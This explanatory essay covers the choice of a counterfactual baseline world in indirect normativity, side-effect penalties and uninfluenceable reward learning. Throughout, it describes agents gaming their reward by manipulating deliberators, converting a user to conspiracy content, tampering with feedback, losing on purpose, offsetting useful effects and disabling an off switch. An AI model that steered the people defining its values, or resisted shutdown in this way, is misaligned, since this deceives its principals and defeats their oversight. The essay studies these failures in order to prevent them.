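# Choosing the counterfactual baseline world for a deliberation that defines an AI's values

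## Why a deliberation that defines values must be placed in some world

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually value. Designers specify a way of arriving at the system's goals instead of listing the goals themselves. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the usual example, in which the goals are whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the approach and discusses it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

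Nobody has a list of goals they would trust a very capable system to maximise to the letter, and people revise their values as they learn. A system that maximised today's list would carry today's mistakes forward indefinitely. A system that instead aims at what people would endorse after thinking for a long time can avoid the mistakes that long thought can correct.

The *deliberation* is the long process of reflection whose outcome defines what the agent should value. The *deliberators* are the people, real or simulated, who carry it out. Their output is the *verdict*, a ranking or scoring of outcomes that the agent maximises. In *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the same structure when he defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The agent can act before it has the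 verdict by estimating what the deliberators would conclude and hedging where it is unsure.

### Christiano's 2012 formalisation

The best-known attempt to make this precise is Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Christiano said he knew of no earlier precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning one that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an agent pursues it without caveats. He did not think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI.

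*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal essay critical of the proposal, describes it in two steps. The first is to make a mathematical model of a single human brain, and the second is to specify a virtual environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. Whatever utility function the brain comes up with is then the agent's. Nobody has to run the simulation. The essay compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which fits on a line but is hopeless to compute exactly. The hope is that a capable agent could still approximate the answer.

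In a reply on the discussion page *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently by Christiano himself, the proposal divides into two ideas. One is a way of specifying a person: put someone in a box, record what goes in and what comes out, and take the simplest model that fits the record. He thought that later work had mostly superseded this. The other, which he considered "probably more important", is to extrapolate a person's values by seeing what that person would actually do in a particular favourable environment. (He revised the proposal in 2021, in a form that does not rest on an inactive agent.)

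The second idea already involves choosing a world, because someone has to specify what the favourable environment is like and how long the person stays there. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that these seemingly technical settings are in effect ethical premises. Its example is hunger, which makes people reason worse and act less charitably. That suggests leaving hunger out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what grounds empathy. Over hundreds of subjective years, a small decision like this could greatly change the conclusion.

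The essay considers the reply that the right utility function may be so salient that almost any reflective mind would find it given enough time, in which case the settings hardly matter. Its author would not bet the future on that, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question in advance. Without such convergence, a definition like "what people would conclude after reflection" is incomplete until it specifies where they reflect, with what around them, and for how long.

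A designer could avoid some of these artificial settings by using the ordinary world, where the deliberators keep their bodies, friends, libraries and institutions, but that world also contains the agent.

### What the agent gains by steering

As an illustration, take an invented town that has to decide what to do with some land. An agent acts at steps 0, 1 and 2. At step 3 the residents finish their deliberation and give a verdict, and the agent then builds what the verdict asks for. The verdict is "parks" with probability q and otherwise "housing". If the verdict is parks, the agent can earn a score of 4. If it is housing, the agent can earn 10, say because housing is easier to deliver in quantity. The agent's expected score is therefore

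4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q.

If the agent doesn't influence the residents, they choose parks with probability 0.8, and the expected score is 5.2. The agent can also nudge them at each of its three steps, and each nudge lowers q by 0.2.

| Nudges | Probability of "parks" (q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8.8 |

Each nudge is worth 1.2 points, so an agent that maximises its expected score nudges three times. It treats the residents' opinion like any other part of the world that affects its score. It can do this without malice or lying, since a nudge might be an accurate report on rents sent the week before a meeting.

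The score shows the agent's incentives, not how good the outcome is. The town at 8.8 is not better off than the town at 5.2. The 4 and the 10 come from two different standards, and the agent raised its score by arranging to be judged by the easier one.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem for agents that learn their reward function (the function that scores what they do) while already maximising it. Human feedback then becomes a target for optimisation. Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. A child who maximises reward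 will ask the mother, which Armstrong and colleagues say is not really learning at all.

They define two properties that a better process could have. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift its expected result, whatever policy the agent follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts that the agent's actions cannot change. In the formal version of the second property, each possible environment μ fixes the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history of actions and observations matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

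P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history), summed over all environments μ.

If both parents are certain to agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same existing answer. If the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to give either answer, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child expects the same even split whichever parent it asks, but its choice of parent determines its career if the two would have disagreed.

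Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit a process that is only unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and the agent normally gets a reward if its colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and deliberately loses.

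The town's deliberation fails even the weaker test, since every nudge moves q. Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a sure loss under every goal it might end up with. The same thing happens in the illustration if each nudge uses up effort worth one point, whatever the agent later builds. After three nudges, parks earn 1 and housing earns 7, so the agent does worse under either verdict than it would have done without nudging. But its expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 5.8, which is higher than the 5.2 it expects without nudging. The agent therefore wastes resources that residents who want parks and residents who want housing would both rather it kept.

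The child only asks a question, but a real deliberation may also change what people value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change in response to what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy content to a user, Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the AI maximises Bob's ratings as they come in, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him the content. If it maximises his final evaluation of everything that happened, converting him increases its reward even over a single step. The verdict at the end of a deliberation is also a final evaluation, so an AI that can influence the deliberation has the same reason to change what the participants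 value.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change that only the AI can trigger. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, then for a long enough planning horizon every optimal policy triggers the change. The theorem concerns ratings given along the way, so it does not directly apply to a verdict given at the end. It still suggests that length is a hazard, and proposals of this kind make the deliberation long on purpose. Shortening the agent's horizon does not reliably prevent the problem, because some influence raises reward immediately. Their example is clickbait, which raises engagement now but reduces trust later, and a recommender with a short horizon optimizes only for the engagement.

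### Reading the verdict in a baseline world

The crudest fix is to skip the deliberation and score the agent by what people value today. Carroll and colleagues call the result "reward lock-in". In their example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns even though the user might have come to question them. Skipping the deliberation defeats the purpose of indirect normativity, which is to let people's values improve before the agent acts on them.

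Another fix is to forbid the AI from affecting people's values at all. Carroll and colleagues test a version of this, in which the AI may follow only policies that let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing.

The remaining option is to separate the deliberation that defines the agent's values from any deliberation the agent can influence. The designers specify a *baseline world*, a counterfactual world in which the deliberation takes place, and score the agent by the verdict there. Suppose the baseline world for the town is one where the agent never nudges anyone. The verdict in that world is "parks" with probability 0.8, and the agent's nudges in the actual world do not change this probability. Its expected score is 5.2 whether it nudges three times or not at all, so it stops nudging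 if doing so has even a slight downside.

Suppose the agent nudges the residents anyway, or something else influences them, and at step 3 they ask for housing. Oddly, an agent confident that the baseline verdict is "parks" will still build parks. It has to work out what the residents would have said in the baseline world and cannot simply ask them, though their actual answer may still be good evidence.

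Carroll and colleagues analyse a closely related scheme, which scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had then if the AI had done nothing. One of the two weaknesses they find is that people in the baseline world get no help from the AI, so the scheme gives up any improvement in their values that the AI could have brought about. This could matter a good deal for a deliberation. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano has the deliberators judge the agent's actions directly, and argues that their reflection then needs to be "as wise as the AI itself". Deliberators would find that hard to achieve in a world without the AI.

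The other weakness is that the agent may still have reasons to change people in the actual world. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will not pursue it without encouragement and would hate the life if he had it. He keeps the ambition when the AI is inactive, so an AI that serves his baseline preferences pushes him into poetry and makes him miserable. Even though the baseline prevents the agent from influencing the verdict, the agent can still harm a person by acting on a bad one.

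To claim that a system influenced someone, one must first answer "relative to what?", as Carroll and colleagues note when they define influence. They compare the system with a policy that always does nothing, and they assume that such a policy exists. For a deliberation, the answer has two parts. The *branch point* is the moment when the baseline world departs from the actual one, and the *default policy* is the fixed behaviour that the agent is assumed to follow in the baseline world. An agent cannot change what happened before the branch point, but anything it had already done by then is part of the baseline world too. If the town's branch point came after step 0, a nudge at step 0 would be part of the baseline world.

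Four candidates keep the agent inactive in the baseline world, and they differ in what inactivity means and when it begins:

- The agent goes on running but from the branch point takes only the *null action*, an action meant to have the same effect as the agent being off for that step; if it does this from the start, the state that results is the *inaction baseline*.
- The agent acts normally until a chosen time, and then somebody shuts it down.
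- Nobody builds the agent, or nobody switches it on, so the branch point lies before its first action.
- The branch point moves forward with the agent, so that at each step the comparison is with the world as it would be had the agent acted as it did until now and then done nothing (the *stepwise inaction baseline*).

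## How a default policy puts the verdict out of the agent's reach

Whichever baseline world the designers choose, they need to define what the deliberators would have concluded there so that the agent can estimate it but cannot change it. The usual method, which Stuart Armstrong developed around 2017, works with any default policy, including one that does nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions about an envelope. If people tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function somebody will put there an hour from now, the agent can write its own and put that in. The third instruction is to maximise the reward function that people would have put there an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still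 put in its own message, but the agent learns nothing from doing so about what people would otherwise have written.

The same approach works when the baseline is a world where the agent is running but idle. Suppose the agent's goal is whatever people would have written on a sheet of paper if it had done nothing. The actual paper is useful to the agent only as evidence of what they would have written, so once the agent has worked that out, it has no further use for the paper.

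### Infer, roll forward, read off

Armstrong's construction starts from a learning process that the agent may be able to influence. Formally this is a rule, ρ, that takes a complete history (everything the agent did and observed) and gives a probability for each reward function. For the town, ρ is the rule "adopt whatever the residents say at step 3". The designers also pick a default policy π. The agent then does three things:

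1. It uses its actual history h to work out how likely each possible environment μ is.
2. It rolls each environment forward from the start as if it had followed π, which gives a probability for every history h′ that could have resulted.
3. It applies ρ to those hypothetical histories and reads off the reward functions it would have learned.

The second and third steps give the baseline verdict for a single environment:

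P(R | μ, π) = Σ P(h′ | π, μ) · P(R | h′, ρ), summed over all complete histories h′.

The agent then averages over environments, using the probabilities from the first step:

P(R | h) = Σ P(μ | h) · P(R | μ, π), summed over all environments μ.

Suppose the agent thinks the invented town has a 0.6 probability of being a town of keen gardeners, who would choose parks with probability 0.9 if left alone. Otherwise, the residents would choose parks with probability 0.65. The overall probability of parks is then 0.8, as before. The agent can search old letters to the local newspaper, and it will find some praising parks with probability 0.8 if the town is a gardening town and 0.3 if it isn't. If it finds them, the probability of a gardening town rises to 0.8 and the probability that the baseline verdict is "parks" rises to 0.85. If it doesn't, these fall to 0.3 and 0.725. The agent has a 0.6 chance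 of finding such letters, so its average estimate after looking is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 0.8, the same as its estimate before looking.

If the agent nudges so hard that residents of either kind of town would ask for housing, their answer is no evidence of which kind of town this is, and the estimate stays at 0.8.

This holds for any actions, because the agent's actual policy drops out of the calculation. P(R | μ, π) involves only the default policy. P(μ | h) does depend on what the agent does and sees, but a Bayesian's expected belief after looking always equals its belief before looking. For any policy the agent actually follows,

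Σ P(h | actual policy) · P(μ | h) = P(μ), summed over all histories h.

The expected verdict is therefore Σ P(μ) · P(R | μ, π), which does not depend on the agent's actual policy. The agent can choose how much it learns about the verdict but cannot influence the verdict itself.

A default policy can be useful for defining a reward even if the agent would do badly by following it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that works the door at a concert and later serves at the bar. At the door it can give people an "18 and over" wristband, refuse them one, or check their ID. At the bar it earns reward for serving anyone who has a wristband. A robot that maximises the combined reward gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore replace the condition "has a wristband" with "would have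 a wristband if the robot always checked ID". Always checking has an expected reward of −1, because the robot loses a point for each check, but under that policy only adults get wristbands. The new condition therefore depends on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change.

The robot still makes ordinary mistakes. Half the customers in the example are adults, and each customer looks the right age with probability 2/3, so a third of those who look old enough are minors. The robot serves everyone who looks old enough because each of them is probably an adult. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the method does not help where people want control over the agent in the actual world. If a human takes a wristband away, this affects the robot's goal only by giving the robot evidence about the customer's age.

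The recipe above replaces the agent's behaviour from its first step. Armstrong's technical note *Counterfactuals on POMDP* covers replacing it from a later step t. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a world with a hidden state that the agent affects but only partly observes. The agent infers the hidden state at step t from everything it has seen, including what it saw after t, then predicts what would follow from that state under the replacement behaviour.

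### The equivalence theorem

Facts about the environment alone fix the odds of each reward function, so the baseline verdict is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, provided the set of possible environments is rich enough. The counterpart has the same expected reward function (the probability-weighted average of the candidates) on every history, and it comes with a set of environments that predicts the same observations. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore behaves identically under either process. The full set of deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions leads to one fixed sequence of observations, is always rich enough.

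The child whose parents answer independently shows how this works. Armstrong and colleagues make that process uninfluenceable by attaching a blended goal to each possible pair of answers. Write B for the banker reward and D for the doctor reward. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5B − 0.5D, and if both would say "doctor" it is 1.5D − 0.5B. If they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" doesn't know what the father would say, so it averages two equally likely cases:

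½(1.5B − 0.5D) + ½(0.5B + 0.5D) = B.

The child behaves exactly as before, but its official goal is now a mixture that neither parent mentioned. Under this goal, success as a doctor counts against the child if both parents favour banking.

So the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. In the earlier example, a chess player swaps goals before the coin toss and then loses on purpose. That process is unriggable, so some uninfluenceable process must produce the same deliberate losing. The proof constructs one by adding environments in which the coin lands one way if the agent swaps and the other way if it doesn't. No observation can rule these out, because the agent sees only one toss. Whether a process counts as uninfluenceable can therefore depend on what the designers assume about tosses that never happened.

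### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the counterfactual method in a small simulation of the career example. The agent moves on a 4 × 3 grid, with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor goal, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, which settles the goal. If it asks neither parent, it treats both goals as equally likely.

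The standard agent adopts the first answer it actually hears. The counterfactual agent's default policy is "walk east three times", which leads to the mother, so the agent's goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. The scores below are for the best policy each agent learns.

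| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own lights | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
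| Always the same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it visits her because only hearing the answer gives it the banker goal. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and scores −0.3 whenever the mother would have disagreed with him.

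The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, because every agent is judged against the mother's answer. The experiments demonstrate the standard agent's pathologies and show that the counterfactual construction removes them in a world small enough to model perfectly. They can't show that the mother was the right parent to ask, because the designers chose her when they wrote the default policy.

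The default policy here is also active. Under a default of asking nobody, the counterfactual agent would give each goal a probability of one half forever, and would take the money even where both parents would say "doctor". An inactive default gives a useful verdict only if the deliberation goes ahead without the agent, as a town meeting does. It doesn't work for a consultation that the agent has to start, which is one reason to consider a default policy of pure learning.

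### Counterfactual reward modelling

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that learn from a user's feedback. An early version, from 2019, presents it as an algorithm called counterfactual reward modelling. For each policy it might follow, the agent predicts the resulting states of the world and user feedback, and infers the user's probable preferences from them. It then predicts the feedback the user would have given had the agent followed a safe policy instead. An ordinary reward model turns this hypothetical feedback into a reward function, and the agent scores the candidate policy by how well the states predicted for it do under this function.

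The 2019 version suggests that developers could train the safe policy in a sandboxed simulation, to a reasonable but perhaps subhuman level of competence. Its example is a grid containing rocks, diamonds, an expert and a fool. The expert's advice reflects what the user wants, while the fool endorses both rocks and diamonds. The safe policy covers only the left half of the grid, where it can meet the expert but not the fool. An agent that has explored the whole grid and talked to both still works out what feedback the safe policy would have produced, so it uses the expert's feedback.

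To check the agent's incentives, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. In this agent's diagram, most variables appear twice, once for the actual world and once for the world under the safe policy. Every chain from the actual feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has no reason to tamper with the feedback except to make it more informative.

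The remaining incentive is to get more information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn their preferences. An agent trying to work out the baseline verdict could put the same pressure on the actual deliberators.

The result also assumes that only the agent responds to the reward function, which is doubtful for a public deliberation. Suppose the baseline verdict in the town is "parks", and the residents will start digging flower beds if they actually decide on parks. The agent still cannot change the baseline verdict that defines its values, but it has a reason to push the actual meeting towards parks, because the residents' work would raise its score.

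The early version contrasts this method with inferring the user's preferences directly and maximising them. Direct inference requires the designers to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible preference, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. These likelihoods cannot be learned from data because nobody observes the true preferences. Counterfactual feedback comes from a safe policy, so the reward model can use it without correcting for corruption, but the agent has to predict it. The 2021 version says this is possible if the reward function results from "learnable and stable causal mechanisms" that work the same way in both worlds. It also notes that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

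### Models that fit the same data

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their definition depends on the specific model of the environment. This matters because different causal models can fit the same observations.

Armstrong's post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* has a minimal example. An agent can wait for a human to confirm one of two reward functions, A or B, or it can pick one at random itself. Both results are equally likely either way. Let the default policy be to wait, and consider three models of the situation:

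- *Open*: nothing settles the result in advance. The human's answer is a matter of chance when it comes, and so is the random draw.
- *Separate*: hidden facts at the start settle what the human would say and how the draw would come out. The two are independent, which makes four equally likely starting states.
- *Linked*: one hidden fact settles both, so that the draw gives A exactly when the human would say A.

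Armstrong's recipe then gives these probabilities that the baseline verdict is A:

| What actually happens | Open | Separate | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waits and the human says A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent draws and gets A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row under the open model looks absurd because the agent followed the default policy and heard the human say A, yet its baseline verdict is an even split. The open model has only one starting state, so the agent can't learn which environment it is in from anything it sees, and running the model forward from the start tosses the human's coin again.

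Armstrong's warning concerns the open and separate models, which predict the same observations. If we ask the natural counterfactual question, what the human would have said given that the agent drew and got A, A and B are equally likely in both models. Armstrong calls such models counterfactually equivalent, but the recipe gives different verdicts in the two under the same default policy.

Rewriting the environment resolves this disagreement. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves that for any finite number of steps, one can rewrite an environment as a counterfactually equivalent model in which all the randomness is in the starting state and everything afterwards is deterministic. He also proves that all such rewritings of an environment allow the same "pure" learning processes, meaning those that only weigh evidence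 about the starting state. The recipe therefore gives the same verdict in all of them, so designers can avoid the absurd row by always using a model of the separate kind. However, the general construction is enormous. For an example with five states and a single choice between two actions, it produces 488,281,250 states, when eight would be enough.

The repair does not help anyone choose between the separate and linked models. The two models match on everything one agent could ever observe, but they differ on what the human would have said after the agent drew. In Armstrong's formal treatment, only several agents sharing one environment could tell the models apart, by having one wait and another draw, then comparing results. A town cannot make this comparison because it cannot hold the same meeting twice from the same starting point, with and without the nudges.

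The town's residents choose parks with probability 0.8 if left alone and 0.2 after three nudges. Suppose the agent has nudged three times, the residents still ask for parks, and the agent has no other evidence about this town. What would the residents have said without the nudges?

| Assumed effect of the nudges | Probability that the baseline verdict is "parks" |
|---|---|
| They only ever move people from parks to housing | 1 |
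| The nudged answer is independent of the unnudged one | 0.8 |
| Residents who would have chosen housing react against the nudges and ask for parks, and the rest switch to housing | 0 |

All three assumptions predict the same 80 and 20 per cent, so records from a thousand similar towns, some nudged and some not, would fit them equally well. The third is far-fetched given what we know about how people respond to pressure, but the designers or the agent have to put that knowledge into the causal model.

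The expected probability of parks stays at 0.8 under each of these assumptions, so the agent can't rig the verdict even if the causal model is wrong. A wrong model can still produce the wrong verdict.

### Predicting a deliberation that never happens

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, use structural causal models and logs of real experience to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Such a model computes each variable from its causes and a noise term, much as Armstrong's rewriting moves all the randomness to the start. Everitt and colleagues cite work of this sort as a way to approximate the counterfactual model that their method needs. But a log records only one outcome per situation, which can leave the verdict undetermined, as in the town example.

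People can check the counterfactual directly for some systems. The 2019 version mentions Armstrong's proposal to train question-answering systems by randomising whether the user reads the answer. When nobody reads it, the answer cannot influence the user, so the counterfactual actually happens and the developers can score the prediction against it. This works because the system answers many questions. But a long deliberation about what to value happens once at most, and it doesn't happen at all in a baseline world where the agent is inactive.

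A deliberation is also harder to predict than a parent's answer. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter argues that people's preferences about long-term outcomes probably don't yet exist in enough detail to act on, and that only reflection can produce them. Another replies that these preferences are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs. Armstrong's construction can work on either view, because the starting state only has to fix the odds of each conclusion. But another reply, evidently Armstrong's, adds that "narrow" values, such as whether someone is having a nice time now, are the same across many counterfactuals, while "ambitious" values about the long-run future depend much more on the counterfactual's details. Indirect normativity requires ambitious values, so the model must predict what people would come to think over many years in one particular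 world, including how the agent's inactivity changes that world.

The designers have to get much of this right before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one "requires that much be sorted out rigorously in advance". Even "asking a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and "parent". For a deliberation, the designers would have to define who counts as a deliberator, when the deliberation is over, and what it means for the agent to have done nothing. If the agent's causal model is wrong, the real deliberators can object, but the agent will treat their objection as evidence and interpret it using the same faulty model.

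## What research on side effects found about baselines

Researchers who study side effects faced the same choice of baseline world, and they could test the options in small simulations. A side effect is a change an agent makes that its task does not require. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room, though it could have gone around it, because its designers rewarded it only for getting across. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so one approach is to penalise it for changing the world in general and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty where the task needs a change. The designers then have to choose which baseline world to measure changes against.

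Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, give the agent a total reward of

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the world's state s deviates from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight on that deviation. (Strictly, the penalty applies to the state the action leads to.) Suppose breaking a vase and breaking eggs for an omelette each count as a deviation of 0.1. Walking around the vase lowers the task reward by 1, and making the omelette raises it by 50. Any β between 10 and 500 then makes the robot spare the vase and still make the omelette.

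### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let reach(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. With γ = 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is 1 − reach(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state.

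This measure gives small and large irreversible changes the same penalty. In the Box test, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both paths therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

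Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of reachability over every state x in the set of possible states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0).

In a world with ten states, all reachable from the baseline state, and no discounting, pushing the box to the right might cut off two states and pushing it into the corner might cut off six. The penalties would then be 0.2β and 0.6β, which gives the agent a reason to take the longer path.

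Attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, generalises this by using a set of auxiliary reward functions in place of states. It penalises any increase or decrease in how much reward the agent could obtain under each function.

### Sushi, vases and three baselines

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld called Sushi. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry human eats the sushi if the dish reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it moves the dish off the belt on the way.

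Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains an uneaten dish. The agent is penalized for this loss of options relative to the starting state, even though the human caused it. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt before the human can eat it. This is called *interference*, which means preventing changes that the agent did not cause, on the grounds that they depart from the baseline.

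The inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to stop the human from eating the sushi. The human would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing, so the eaten sushi no longer counts as a deviation from the baseline.

But the inaction baseline creates a different problem, as the Vase gridworld shows. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a one-time reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline world the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so saving the vase counts as a deviation. If the agent would need three steps to bring about the baseline state, the unreachability measure penalizes it by about 0.03β at every step while the vase is whole. Once the agent has collected its reward, it avoids further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. This is called *offsetting*, which means that the agent undoes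 its own useful effects to return to the baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by starting each comparison from the previous state. The agent receives the penalty for taking the vase off the belt only once, in the same step as the reward. After that, the vase would stay intact even if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

### What the experiments found

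Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three deviation measures, with and without discounting where this was practical, and compared penalties on losses alone with penalties on any change. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning and had a perfect model of what the null action would lead to. Each ran for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored behaviour with a performance function hidden from the agent, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour that the gridworld tests for.

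| Gridworld | Score without a penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility interfere; unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | 0.98 | All pass | Five of eight versions offset, two pass, one is mixed | All pass |
| Box | 0 | Relative reachability and attainable utility pass; unreachability fails | Same | Same |

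Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline only by accident. The belt keeps moving regardless of what the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and has no effect on behaviour. The two versions that pass Vase with the inaction baseline are undiscounted and count only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so they don't penalise it and the agent has nothing to offset.

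An agent with no side-effect penalty does well in the Sushi and Vase environments. The penalty introduces the faults of interference and offsetting, and the baseline determines which of them appears.

For each design, the researchers chose the β that gave the best average performance. The failures are convincing because those designs failed even at their best setting. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer who could already measure true performance would have little need for a penalty.

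In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability and attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they counted any change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting any change also discourages the agent from making desirable improvements. They have no result for the stepwise baseline in this test because their implementation assumes a deterministic environment.

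### A definition of interference

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference, which the Sushi gridworld only illustrates. The paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. So in addition to its task reward, the agent gets an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks.

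One can test for interference by setting the task reward to zero, since an agent with no task should do nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy then earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.

The simplest example has two states. By default the world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second, but the agent can hold it in the first. Let F(1) and F(2) be the probabilities that a future task requires the first or the second state. Holding the world back earns more auxiliary reward whenever

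F(1) > (1 − γ) · F(2).

With γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to interfere unless people are at least a hundred times as likely to want the second state as the first. This is because it can still reach the second state later if it interferes, but can't return to the first once the world has moved on.

To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too, and only once the slower of the two would have finished. If the human would have eaten the sushi by default, the agent gets no credit for any future task involving that sushi. They prove that with this comparison, doing nothing is optimal in a deterministic environment with no task reward. When a neural network approximated the auxiliary reward, the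 comparison reduced interference from an average of 0.64 times per episode to 0.05, and the rate of side effects in the other gridworlds did not change.

The proof does not extend to chance events. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna considers a human who has a 10 per cent chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the human was going to come, the agent should leave the dish for them, and if nobody was coming, destroying it would be a side effect. The agent's action should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, but an average over both possibilities doesn't separate the two cases. Krakovna suggests fixing the random seed, which works in a simulation but has no clear equivalent in the real world. The question of what the town's residents would have said without the nudges has the same problem.

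### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline did best in the 2018 experiments, but its simple form misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. One step after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt, so the breakage counts as something that would have happened anyway.

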